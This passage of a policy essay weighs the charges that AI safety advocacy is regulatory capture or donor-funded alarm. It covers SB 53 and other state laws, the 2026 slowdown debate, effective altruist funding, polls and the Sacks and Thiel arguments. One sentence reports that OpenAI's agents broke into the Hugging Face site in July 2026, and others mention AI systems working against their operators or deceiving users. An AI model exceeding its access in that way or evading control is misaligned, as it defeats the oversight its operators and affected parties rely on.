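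Clark's proposals were much milder than his imagery. He wanted the public to force AI companies to release data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. But he also said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan.

Sacks, then the White House AI czar, replied on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

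White House adviser Sriram Krishnan soon joined in, complaining of an "AI safety industrial complex" that was using its influence in California to make law for the whole country. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". His venture firm, Greylock, had invested in the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks responded by accusing Hoffman of funding "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, and by then the two men had stopped discussing whether any law had harmed a start-up.

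On October 21, Dario Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic preferred a national standard and had backed California's SB 53 only because Congress was too slow. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main duties, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also argued that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them are its customers.

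The point about customers applies to start-ups that build apps on Anthropic's models, but the charge of regulatory capture is about start-ups that train their own models and compete with Anthropic. Amodei's point about the exemption is stronger, and readers can verify it.

### Who the state laws cover

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), two weeks before the quarrel. The fullest account of the bill's terms is *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

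The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory owned by a large technology company gets no exemption. The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

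The table compares a start-up that has $20 million in revenue with a developer above the $500 million line.

| Duty under SB 53 | Start-up with $20 million, using another company's model | Start-up with $20 million, training a model above 10^26 operations | Developer above $500 million, training such a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | No | Yes, with a yearly review |
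| Publish a report with each new model | No | Basic facts, such as release date, languages and intended uses | The same facts, plus summaries of catastrophic risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | No | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
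| Protect whistleblowers | No special duty | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
| Largest fine | None | None in the law's penalty clause | $1 million per violation |

Few start-ups belong in the middle column. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed. At $2 an hour, that comes to about $140 million, or seven years of the start-up's revenue, so only a company with very rich backers would attempt it. But newer chips do the same work for less, and more companies will reach the threshold as costs fall unless the legislature raises it. California's technology department must recommend updates every year from 2027.

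SB 53's $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that can incur it. The law requires no license and gives no official the power to block a model's release. By Stigler's standard, it is poorly suited to keeping out competitors, because established firms bear nearly all of the burden.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, says that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, down from $10 million in the bill the legislature originally passed. California's legislators also cut their maximum fine tenfold.

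Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and resembles the other two laws, but its enforcement goes further. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. California's legislators removed a similar requirement from SB 53 to satisfy opponents. The audit is the most expensive requirement in any of these laws, and Illinois also imposes it on large developers.

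### Indirect costs to start-ups and open models

Safety rules can still affect companies that are exempt from them. Conversable Economist (2022) summarizes an argument by Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, that even useful regulation can favor large firms. Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which established firms can afford far more easily than small innovators. Dodd-Frank made banks safer but drove many smaller ones out of business. If AI rules developed in the same way, today's exemptions might not be enough to protect small companies.

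Anthropic has given critics some reason to expect that safety rules will later reach smaller companies. When it endorsed SB 53, it said lawmakers should build on the bill by requiring more detail about tests and letting regulators update the rules. It also warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models. These requests are sensible for anyone who takes the danger seriously, because better methods will let smaller companies train dangerous models, but a company that wanted the rules to cover its smaller rivals later would make the same requests.

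Matt Perault, who heads AI policy at Andreessen's firm, wants to avoid favoring large companies by regulating harmful uses of AI rather than its development. He makes the case in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* ("little tech" is the firm's name for start-ups). His approach would spare start-ups that train models, but it would not necessarily be lighter for small businesses. Colorado's 2024 act, for example, regulated uses of AI and required yearly assessments.

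Open-weight models are a harder case because anyone can download their trained parameters, and the developer cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them. Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, asked legislators to state clearly that a developer has no duties for models that unrelated parties have substantially modified. They argued that SB 53 could chill innovation without that assurance. If a large developer stopped releasing weights because it lacked the assurance, start-ups that build on free models would suffer even though the law did not apply to them. SB 53 could plausibly hurt small companies in this way, although nobody has shown that it has.

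### What the companies lobbied for

If large AI companies expected safety laws to protect them, they should have supported those laws. Most did the opposite.

The earlier California bill, SB 1047, was much tougher than SB 53. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and required safety protocols before training, the ability to shut a model down, and outside auditors. Fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 percent for a repeat offense. For a model at the threshold, those fines would be about $10 million and $30 million. OpenAI and many investors opposed the bill.

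Anthropic's position changed over time. After winning amendments to SB 1047, it gave the bill lukewarm support. Amodei wrote to Newsom on August 21, 2024, that the bill was "substantially improved" but that the company was "not certain" it was worth its costs, as Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports. Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later Anthropic criticized the bill's "prescriptive technical mandates", and Amodei told KQED that the company had had "mixed feelings" because precise tests would soon go out of date. He liked that SB 53 distinguished between large and small companies, and said that Anthropic did not want to "even just be accused of stifling competition".

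Anthropic was the only major AI company that openly backed SB 53, according to The Decoder, which also mentions reports that OpenAI used legal threats to pressure the law's supporters. In August 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom urging him not to pass rules that could drive start-ups out of California. The letter did not name SB 53, but Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, said it was full of "misleading garbage" about the bill, according to AI News.

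Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, so Anthropic did not create it on its own. The committee's list of supporters has more than 50 entries, including labor unions, parents' groups and the University of California. This is hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim that one company was "principally responsible" for state regulation in general, especially because most of the AI laws states enacted in 2025 had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

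The clearest request to burden small developers came from the bill's opponents. The same three trade groups, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, objected that SB 53 exempted small companies. They wrote that lawmakers should focus on "model risk, not developer size", because small companies can also build dangerous models, and cited DeepSeek. The objection may have been sincere, since Newsom's own expert group had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. If legislators had taken the advice, the start-up in the table's middle column would have had to write a safety framework and would have faced fines.

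A narrower version of the capture charge still stands. A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. Anthropic already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, so SB 53 required little new work from it. The company said openly that without the law, competition might tempt laboratories to cut back on safety and disclosure, and that the law would create "a level playing field". But its gain would come at the expense of other large companies that had disclosed less, whereas Sacks's accusation was about start-ups.

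### The 2026 slowdown proposals

The slowdown that Amodei, Altman and Musk endorsed in September 2026 gave critics better evidence than reporting laws did. In a coordinated slowdown, competitors agree to do less work, rather than just describe it as a reporting law requires. Antitrust law exists largely to stop such agreements. If the leading developers all spend less on new models, they save money and keep their positions while customers wait longer for better products.

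If only the leading AI companies agreed to slow down, smaller rivals would have time to catch up, but a limit on every company's pace would protect the leaders' advantage for as long as the limit lasted.

Amodei asked the government for narrow antitrust exemptions so that companies could hold specific safety discussions. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI down amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press covered the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The complaint is only an allegation, and courts normally want evidence of an actual agreement, not just similar public statements by executives.

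The request for a waiver is ambiguous evidence. Companies forming a cartel do not usually ask the government for permission in public, but even a narrow exemption would let direct competitors discuss the pace of their work in private. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

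Zhou (2026) notes in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* that on the day of the lawsuit, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate models. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work. Evaluators could become bootleggers in Yandle's sense, because they would profit from any law that makes testing compulsory. Jensen Huang had made a similar accusation about fears of AI hacking on September 10: "What better way to create demand than by manufacturing a problem?" His company, Nvidia, had just reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, including $89 billion from data centers, so he had at least as much to lose from a slowdown as the evaluators had to gain from testing.

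In a September 22 essay for Reason, a libertarian magazine, Matthew Petti wrote that safety advocates and industry leaders were pushing to keep AI in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly". He argued that a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public with less understanding of AI and without the tools to defend itself against harmful uses. This is a serious objection to licensing and bans, which would concentrate the technology even if every supporter were sincere. It has little force against SB 53, which doesn't restrict research and requires the largest companies to disclose more.

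Anthropic's six-week training delay in November fits the theory less well, because a company that wanted a cartel would have waited for the others.

On November 18 the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, from The Next Web, names the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute among the signers. The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

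The attack came as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, when bad publicity could be especially expensive. This is strong evidence that prominent safety advocates are not working on the company's behalf. Anthropic may still benefit from the rules they want, just as Yandle's Baptists helped the bootleggers without being on their side.

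## The claim that wealthy donors manufacture public fear

Sacks and other critics say that AI safety advocates, unlike the Baptists in Yandle's story, are paid. They say a few rich donors, mostly connected to effective altruism, fund the think tanks, fellowships, journalism and campaigns that warn about AI. On this view, the public is worried about AI only because of this money.

Grant records can show who paid whom, but the critics have offered much less evidence that the payments changed what ordinary people think.

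### The funded advisers in Washington

Most later versions of the claim draw on a report Politico published on October 13, 2023. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) revealed that Open Philanthropy, the effective altruism funder now called Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some were already taking part in negotiations over AI regulation. A week later, in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) found that several well-funded AI think tanks had opened in the city within months, most of them linked to effective altruism.

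Open Philanthropy also funded older institutions such as the think tank RAND, giving it $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and another $10 million in May for biosecurity, according to Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023). That October, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that its analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. So the network had real influence and used some of it to support restrictions on China.

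Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy funded. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, criticized Horizon, saying that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest, according to the Washington Examiner. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organization and that the foundation had no say in choosing, training or placing its fellows. The New American, a magazine tied to the right-wing John Birch Society, included his reply in an article about the network's "tentacles". Levine's reply doesn't fully answer Stretton, because a foundation can get the policies it wants without day-to-day control, by funding people who already agree with it.

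In 2023 the critics thought this money was helping AI companies. Bordelon wrote that they feared a focus on distant dangers would distract Congress from rules "that would tie the hands of tech firms". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, argued that licensing would entrench the few large companies in Open Philanthropy's network. Two years later Sacks cited much the same network as a threat to American AI companies.

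### Weiss-Blatt's map and the $1 billion

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, estimated in Techdirt in December 2023 that effective altruist organizations had spent half a billion dollars since 2014 on reducing existential risk from AI. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy. The rest came from FTX's Future Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. She left out spending on more immediate problems such as privacy, fairness and jobs.

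Weiss-Blatt also mapped hundreds of organizations and concluded that they were a "top down" movement. Sriram Krishnan complained about an "AI safety industrial complex" in October 2025, and the next month Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt's research in a post on X about a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks blamed "propaganda money" for turning Americans against AI, and that the sum attached to the claim was by then more than $1 billion.

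The figure grew from half a billion dollars to a billion largely because it came to include the Future of Life Institute's money. Weiss-Blatt explained in a later post on X that her two tallies, of $500 million and $883 million, had omitted the institute's $665 million. Including it brought the totals to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. Nearly all of that $665 million came from a single gift in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the institute a huge quantity of Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke.

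The institute's windfall therefore makes up more than half of the smaller total. The windfall is money the institute received, whereas the other figures are grants that funders paid out. Adding them together gives a fair idea of the resources available to the movement, but not of what anyone has spent on persuading the public.

Common funding doesn't prove coordination either. The latest full version of the claim, Wang's *INVESTIGATION* (2026), describes a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Wang wrote it for the Stanford Review, a conservative student paper that Peter Thiel co-founded. Matthew Adelstein, a student who blogs in defense of effective altruism, told Roytburg that the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map were "more fragmented and less sinister" than she and Sacks suggested. The Center for AI Safety's actions support Adelstein's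 view. Weiss-Blatt reported in 2023 that over 90 percent of the center's money came from Open Philanthropy, a funder that Anthropic's executives favor, yet in November 2026 the center organized the statement that called Anthropic unsafe.

### What the money paid for

Sacks's word "propaganda" would fit money spent on advocacy, but neither of Weiss-Blatt's totals separates advocacy from technical research, and nobody has published a reliable breakdown. The difference matters because a grant to test whether a model deceives its users may produce no publicity, or may produce reassuring results.

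Some of the largest grants went to technical work. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and listed the grant under risks from advanced AI. Early in 2025 it invited applications for about $40 million of technical safety research. That November it gave $36 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their operators. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026, the company hired Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyze the breach. This suggests that OpenAI saw Redwood as a source of technical expertise, not propaganda.

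Other grants do pay for people who shape opinion. The Tarbell Center, which runs fellowships for journalists who cover AI, names Open Philanthropy as its largest donor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

Until recently, however, wealthy donors mainly targeted elite institutions rather than the general public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging these institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that paying for social videos is a change of strategy. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, is among the groups that made the change. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* drew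 1.8 million. This Week in Startups' *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex* says that the Future of Life Institute and the Seismic Foundation have also worked with influencers, and that the messages concern superintelligence rather than jobs.

Those view counts are the best evidence for manufactured alarm. ControlAI paid for an audience nearly 200 times larger than the one that found it unprompted. But this happened late in the story, and view counts don't show whether viewers changed their minds.

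### Sam Bankman-Fried's gifts and his stake in Anthropic

Sacks named Sam Bankman-Fried as one of the campaign's financiers, and Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* counts him among the largest EA donors. His Future Fund opened in February 2022 and by September had committed about $160 million to causes that included AI safety and pandemic prevention. The Center for AI Safety received $6.5 million from FTX that year, and the managers of the bankrupt exchange later demanded records about the money.

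Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He could therefore have funded the open letters of 2023 and later campaigns only through grants paid before the bankruptcy. A jury convicted him in November 2023 of stealing about $10 billion from customers and investors, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Bankman-Fried was connected to Anthropic as an investor. In 2022 his companies invested $500 million for a stake of about 8 percent. FTX's bankruptcy managers sold the entire stake in 2024 for roughly $1.3 billion to repay creditors. The investment shows how closely EA money was tied to one AI company, but Bankman-Fried has had no financial interest in Anthropic since the sale.

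### Coefficient Giving and the money from AI shares

Most of the money cited in this argument is not for AI safety, though people often quote the sums as if all of it were. Coefficient Giving funds many other causes. The sums are about to get much larger, but the "third wave" of philanthropy that Smith describes, which would come from Anthropic and OpenAI's share listings, could go to almost anything.

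| Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $500 million | EA grants on existential risk from AI, 2014 to 2023 |
| $7 billion | All of Coefficient Giving's grants since 2011, for every cause |
| $2 billion | Its expected giving in 2026, for every cause |
| $370 billion | New philanthropic assets if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares as planned, as estimated by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe |
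| About $40 billion a year | Giving from those assets if donors spend a tenth of them annually |

Other estimates differ. Fortune (2026) cites a Forbes figure of roughly $300 billion. Pirate Wires (2026), a technology site hostile to effective altruism, puts the money already pledged at "well over $100 billion" and says the movement asks Americans "to care less about america". The site's complaint has some basis, since effective altruists hold that a life abroad counts as much as a life at home. But a person can believe that and still fear AI's effect on Americans.

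The new money also complicates the theory about donors' motives. Donors whose fortunes consist of Anthropic shares would lose money if a slowdown lowered the share price, so funding public alarm would go against their financial interests, and they might avoid doing it. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warns that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the valuations of the companies under scrutiny.

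Critics on the left think the donors are too soft on the industry. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants people outside the movement to take the lead. Hauser (2026), in *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, suggests that advocates who truly expected catastrophe would give up more of their other preferences to prevent it. Like Sacks, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) describes money circulating among a small group of like-minded people.

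### The 83 percent and 39 percent poll

Sacks cited the gap between China's 83 percent and America's 39 percent as evidence that the donors' money had worked, and he attributed the gap to propaganda. He later used the same figures at Davos.

Stanford published the figures in its 2025 *AI Index*, but the polling company Ipsos collected them in spring 2024. Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether they agreed that products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Someone could agree and still fear extinction, or disagree because a chatbot had made customer service worse.

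Some results from the same survey do not fit Sacks's explanation well. Only 36 percent of Dutch respondents and 40 percent of Canadians agreed, though few of the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map have made those countries their main target. When Ipsos asked the same question in late 2021, before ChatGPT and the open letters about extinction, 78 percent of Chinese respondents and 35 percent of Americans agreed. While the warnings became famous, the gap between the two countries grew by one percentage point and American opinion became slightly more favorable.

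The warnings may have had an effect even though the gap stayed stable. ChatGPT may have made more people optimistic than the warnings frightened, in which case American optimism would have risen further without the warnings. Still, most of the gap existed before the campaign that supposedly caused it, and it has several other possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Data that would test it |
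|---|---|
| Donor-funded warnings frightened Americans | Experiments that show the warnings to a random half of a sample, then measure how long any effect lasts |
| Americans worry about jobs, cheating and bias | Open-ended questions that let people give their own reasons |
| Chinese respondents trust their government and companies more | Comparisons between people in both countries who report the same level of trust |
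| Decades of fast growth taught Chinese people to expect gains from technology | Comparisons across countries and age groups with different experiences of growth |
| Online panels in China over-represent educated city dwellers | A sample that includes rural and older people in their true proportions |
| Censorship limits bad news about AI, or makes people careful about what they tell a pollster | Survey methods that hide each person's individual answer from the interviewer |

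Several of these explanations could be true at once. Ipsos cautions that its online samples in China and some other countries are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. High scores in Indonesia (80 percent) and Thailand (77 percent) fit the economic growth explanation better than the Chinese censorship one, since neither country controls information as tightly as China does.

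Adelstein favors the second explanation in the table. He told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI "are not the ones the billionaires talk about", and Weiss-Blatt has supplied evidence for this view. Reletter, a newsletter directory, summarizes one of her articles as saying that years of "human extinction" narratives "failed to resonate with the public". If that is right, the donors paid for a message that most people ignored, and the public's distrust of AI must come mainly from other sources.

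### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

OpenAI had its own theory about who was behind its critics, and in 2025 it used a lawsuit to look for proof. Elon Musk was suing the company over its plan to become a more conventional business. Encode, a small nonprofit that had co-sponsored California's SB 53, filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. Krietzberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* that OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, in early August. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena to his home during dinner.

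Encode had three full-time employees. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's leaders seemed to suspect a conspiracy backed by Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and that at least two other AI governance groups got similar demands. Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 to tell the story publicly. He said Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to its staff, and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit "to intimidate their critics".

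Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas a routine step. He said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that a safety group's decision to side with Musk raised "legitimate questions". He added that the law firm's usual courier happened to be a deputy and had phoned Calvin in advance. Kwon also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53.

He then published the list of requests, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces with hostile commentary in *OpenAI #15*. Several concern Musk, as Kwon said. But one covers the identity of every funder of Encode, with amounts and dates, and another covers all documents about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI". Kwon explained that lawyers usually begin with broad wording and narrow it in negotiation. That is common practice, but requests limited to Musk would have been enough to answer the question he said he was asking.

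The case of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, is harder to explain as routine. OpenAI demanded funding sources and communications about the restructuring from the group and Tyler Johnston, who runs it, though Johnston said neither had any part in the lawsuit. Johnston wrote that if the company had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". Kwon replied that the group's newness and its support for Musk's opposition to the restructuring raised questions about who was funding it.

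OpenAI has not shown that Musk or Zuckerberg was secretly paying either group. Calvin said that Encode objected to OpenAI's demand for private communications and never received an answer.

### Whether the donors hide their role

Open Philanthropy's grants were public, although Fortune (2023) described its influence in Washington as covert. The organization published a database of the grants, and Weiss-Blatt built her totals from that kind of public record. Campos and Schiff also study the donors in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a chapter of an academic handbook.

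A public database only helps people who know to consult it. A senator may not know who pays the salary of a fellow who advises them, and a newspaper reader may not know who trained the reporter. American charities can also keep most donors' names out of their public tax filings. When one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, supplied nearly all of Coefficient Giving's money, the funder's name on a grant was enough to identify the source. Donors could become harder to identify as the organization takes money from more people. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university center on philanthropy, that over $200 million of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025 came from other donors.

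### Whether funding makes the warnings false

Warnings about AI could be correct even if a single billionaire had paid for every one ever published. As Adelstein put it, the fact that some wealthy people take a risk seriously "isn't an argument against it". Drug companies pay for most trials of their own drugs, and regulators respond by examining the data more closely, not by assuming that the drugs don't work.

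Funding does affect how much it matters that many people agree. Hundreds of organizations that depend on a few donors are not hundreds of independent judgments, because donors choose whom to fund and groups that disagree with them may never open. It makes sense to look for informed people whose income doesn't depend on the answer.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get higher priority. The survey is good evidence that the concern exists well outside the funded network, though the researchers could be wrong about the risk. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, has taken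 money from Open Philanthropy, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, but neither problem makes the respondents dependent on the donors.

Yoshua Bengio began warning about catastrophic risk in 2023 and started a safety nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 with money from Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and others. That money can't have caused an opinion he already held, but it did give him a larger platform.

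In response to Sacks, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that the foundation saw enormous potential in AI and some unprecedented risks. The spokesperson called this "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum" and said the foundation supported nonpartisan work on both.

Advocates add that the critics have donors too. If funding discredits an argument, it also discredits the case against regulation. Sacks co-founded a venture firm, Craft Ventures. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* that OpenAI's president and Andreessen's firm backed a super PAC with $100 million to oppose tougher AI laws. That is a fifth of what Weiss-Blatt counted for the whole EA effort over a decade. Two months after his first report, Bordelon revealed that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies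 were helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress through a scientific association.

A critic could answer that people expect companies to lobby for themselves and discount what they say, while a charity's warning sounds disinterested. That is a good reason to tell audiences who paid for the warning, but they would still have to judge whether it is true.

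## The claim that AI safety leads to world government

This is the claim that the word "globalist" fits best. It takes the advocates' fears seriously, at least for the sake of argument:

1. One unsafe AI system, built anywhere, could endanger everyone.
2. So control over AI must reach every country.
3. Control that reaches every country requires a power above nations.
4. A power above nations would be worse than the risk from AI.

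Advocates who fear extinction make the argument's first step themselves, and the second seems to follow from it. The argument also doesn't depend on anyone being greedy or dishonest, because a sincere person could help build a tyranny by accident.

### The All-In episode of May 2025

David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, made a political version of the argument on May 31, 2025, in the All-In Podcast episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*. He described effective altruists, former Biden officials and Anthropic as "a very tightly wound network" and said their real agenda was global AI governance. He said they wanted to regulate AI "supranationally" as well as within each country.

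Sacks began with policies, saying that a quick search for "global compute governance" would turn up limits on access to advanced chips, safety rules, ethical requirements and "international, you call them globalist, agreements". He saw the same policies in Biden's record, which included an executive order on AI, the AI Safety Institute, a series of international summits and the "diffusion rule", a worldwide licensing system for American chips.

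Sacks then turned to people with ties to Anthropic. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on AI in Biden's White House, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, had both moved to the company. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. Sacks talked as if Karnofsky still handed out Open Philanthropy's money, but Karnofsky had joined Anthropic early that year.

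Sacks accepted that a superintelligence might escape human control, but he thought a Chinese victory in the AI race was a more likely danger. He said the worst danger was "the risk that government uses it to control all of us". He believed that before Trump's election the country had been heading for a system in which the government would pick two or three winning AI companies, which would build "woke" values into their models in return. In a post on X, he accused bureaucrats and "globalist institutions" of using AI governance for "a massive power grab".

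The diffusion rule is a poor example of globalism, although the personal ties and the overlap in policy are real. The rule would have let the US Commerce Department decide which countries could buy large numbers of American chips, and no international body would have had a vote. Foreign governments disliked it because it gave Washington so much power over them.

### Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the risk of human extinction from AI very seriously, answered the episode point by point in June 2025. He mainly objected that the hosts treated separate things as one plot, moving from global AI governance to chip controls, then to Biden's whole AI policy, and then to diversity programs. He wrote that people who worry about extinction mostly don't care whether a chatbot is "woke", and that Google produced its notorious image of a black George Washington without their help.

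He also denied that the network wanted to pause AI. He said this was false of Open Philanthropy, Anthropic and the great majority of effective altruist projects, and that a pause might destroy Anthropic. He granted that Anthropic's hiring of several Biden officials looked bad from the hosts' point of view, but pointed out that the company also employed Republican-aligned policy staff. He traced the story about two or three chosen companies to Marc Andreessen and thought it was at best a misunderstanding of something a Biden official had said.

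Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic wasn't seeking a pause in 2025, when it was telling Congress how to keep America ahead of China. His reply is less convincing for the movement as a whole. Open Philanthropy had given millions of dollars to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) before its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called for a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI in 2023. Sacks attributed a minority's goal to the whole movement, but some of that minority's money did come from the donors he named.

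### Thiel's Antichrist lectures

Peter Thiel has thought about the problem for longer and describes it in religious terms. He explained his view in a December 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, a conservative think tank at Stanford. The Singju Post published the transcript as *Part II* (2024).

Thiel started from two novels of the early 1900s in which the Antichrist, the final tyrant of Christian prophecy, takes over the world. He thinks both have a plot hole, because neither author explains why everybody submits. Since 1945, fear of weapons that could destroy civilization has been a plausible reason. Thiel's Antichrist would win power "by talking about Armageddon all the time" and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from St. Paul.

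Thiel applied this to AI. To stop anyone from programming a dangerous system, he said, a world government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". He thought nobody could check such a state's power, and compared it to East Germany without a border to flee across. He added that its taxes would be very high. Thiel agrees that the new technologies are dangerous, but thinks giving them up would be even more dangerous. Without growth, he argues, politics would become a fight over who gets what and push society toward totalitarian rule.

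He did not reject all international agreements. He suggested that countries send people who don't believe in free trade to negotiate their trade treaties, since skeptics would read the details. By the same logic, a government could send skeptics of AI regulation to negotiate an AI treaty.

In four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025, Thiel called Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science", according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025). He also counted tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as parts of an "Antichrist-like system". *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*, from The Nerd Reich, a newsletter hostile to Thiel, reports Yudkowsky's reply that authorities in several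 denominations had found Thiel's views incompatible with ordinary Christian belief.

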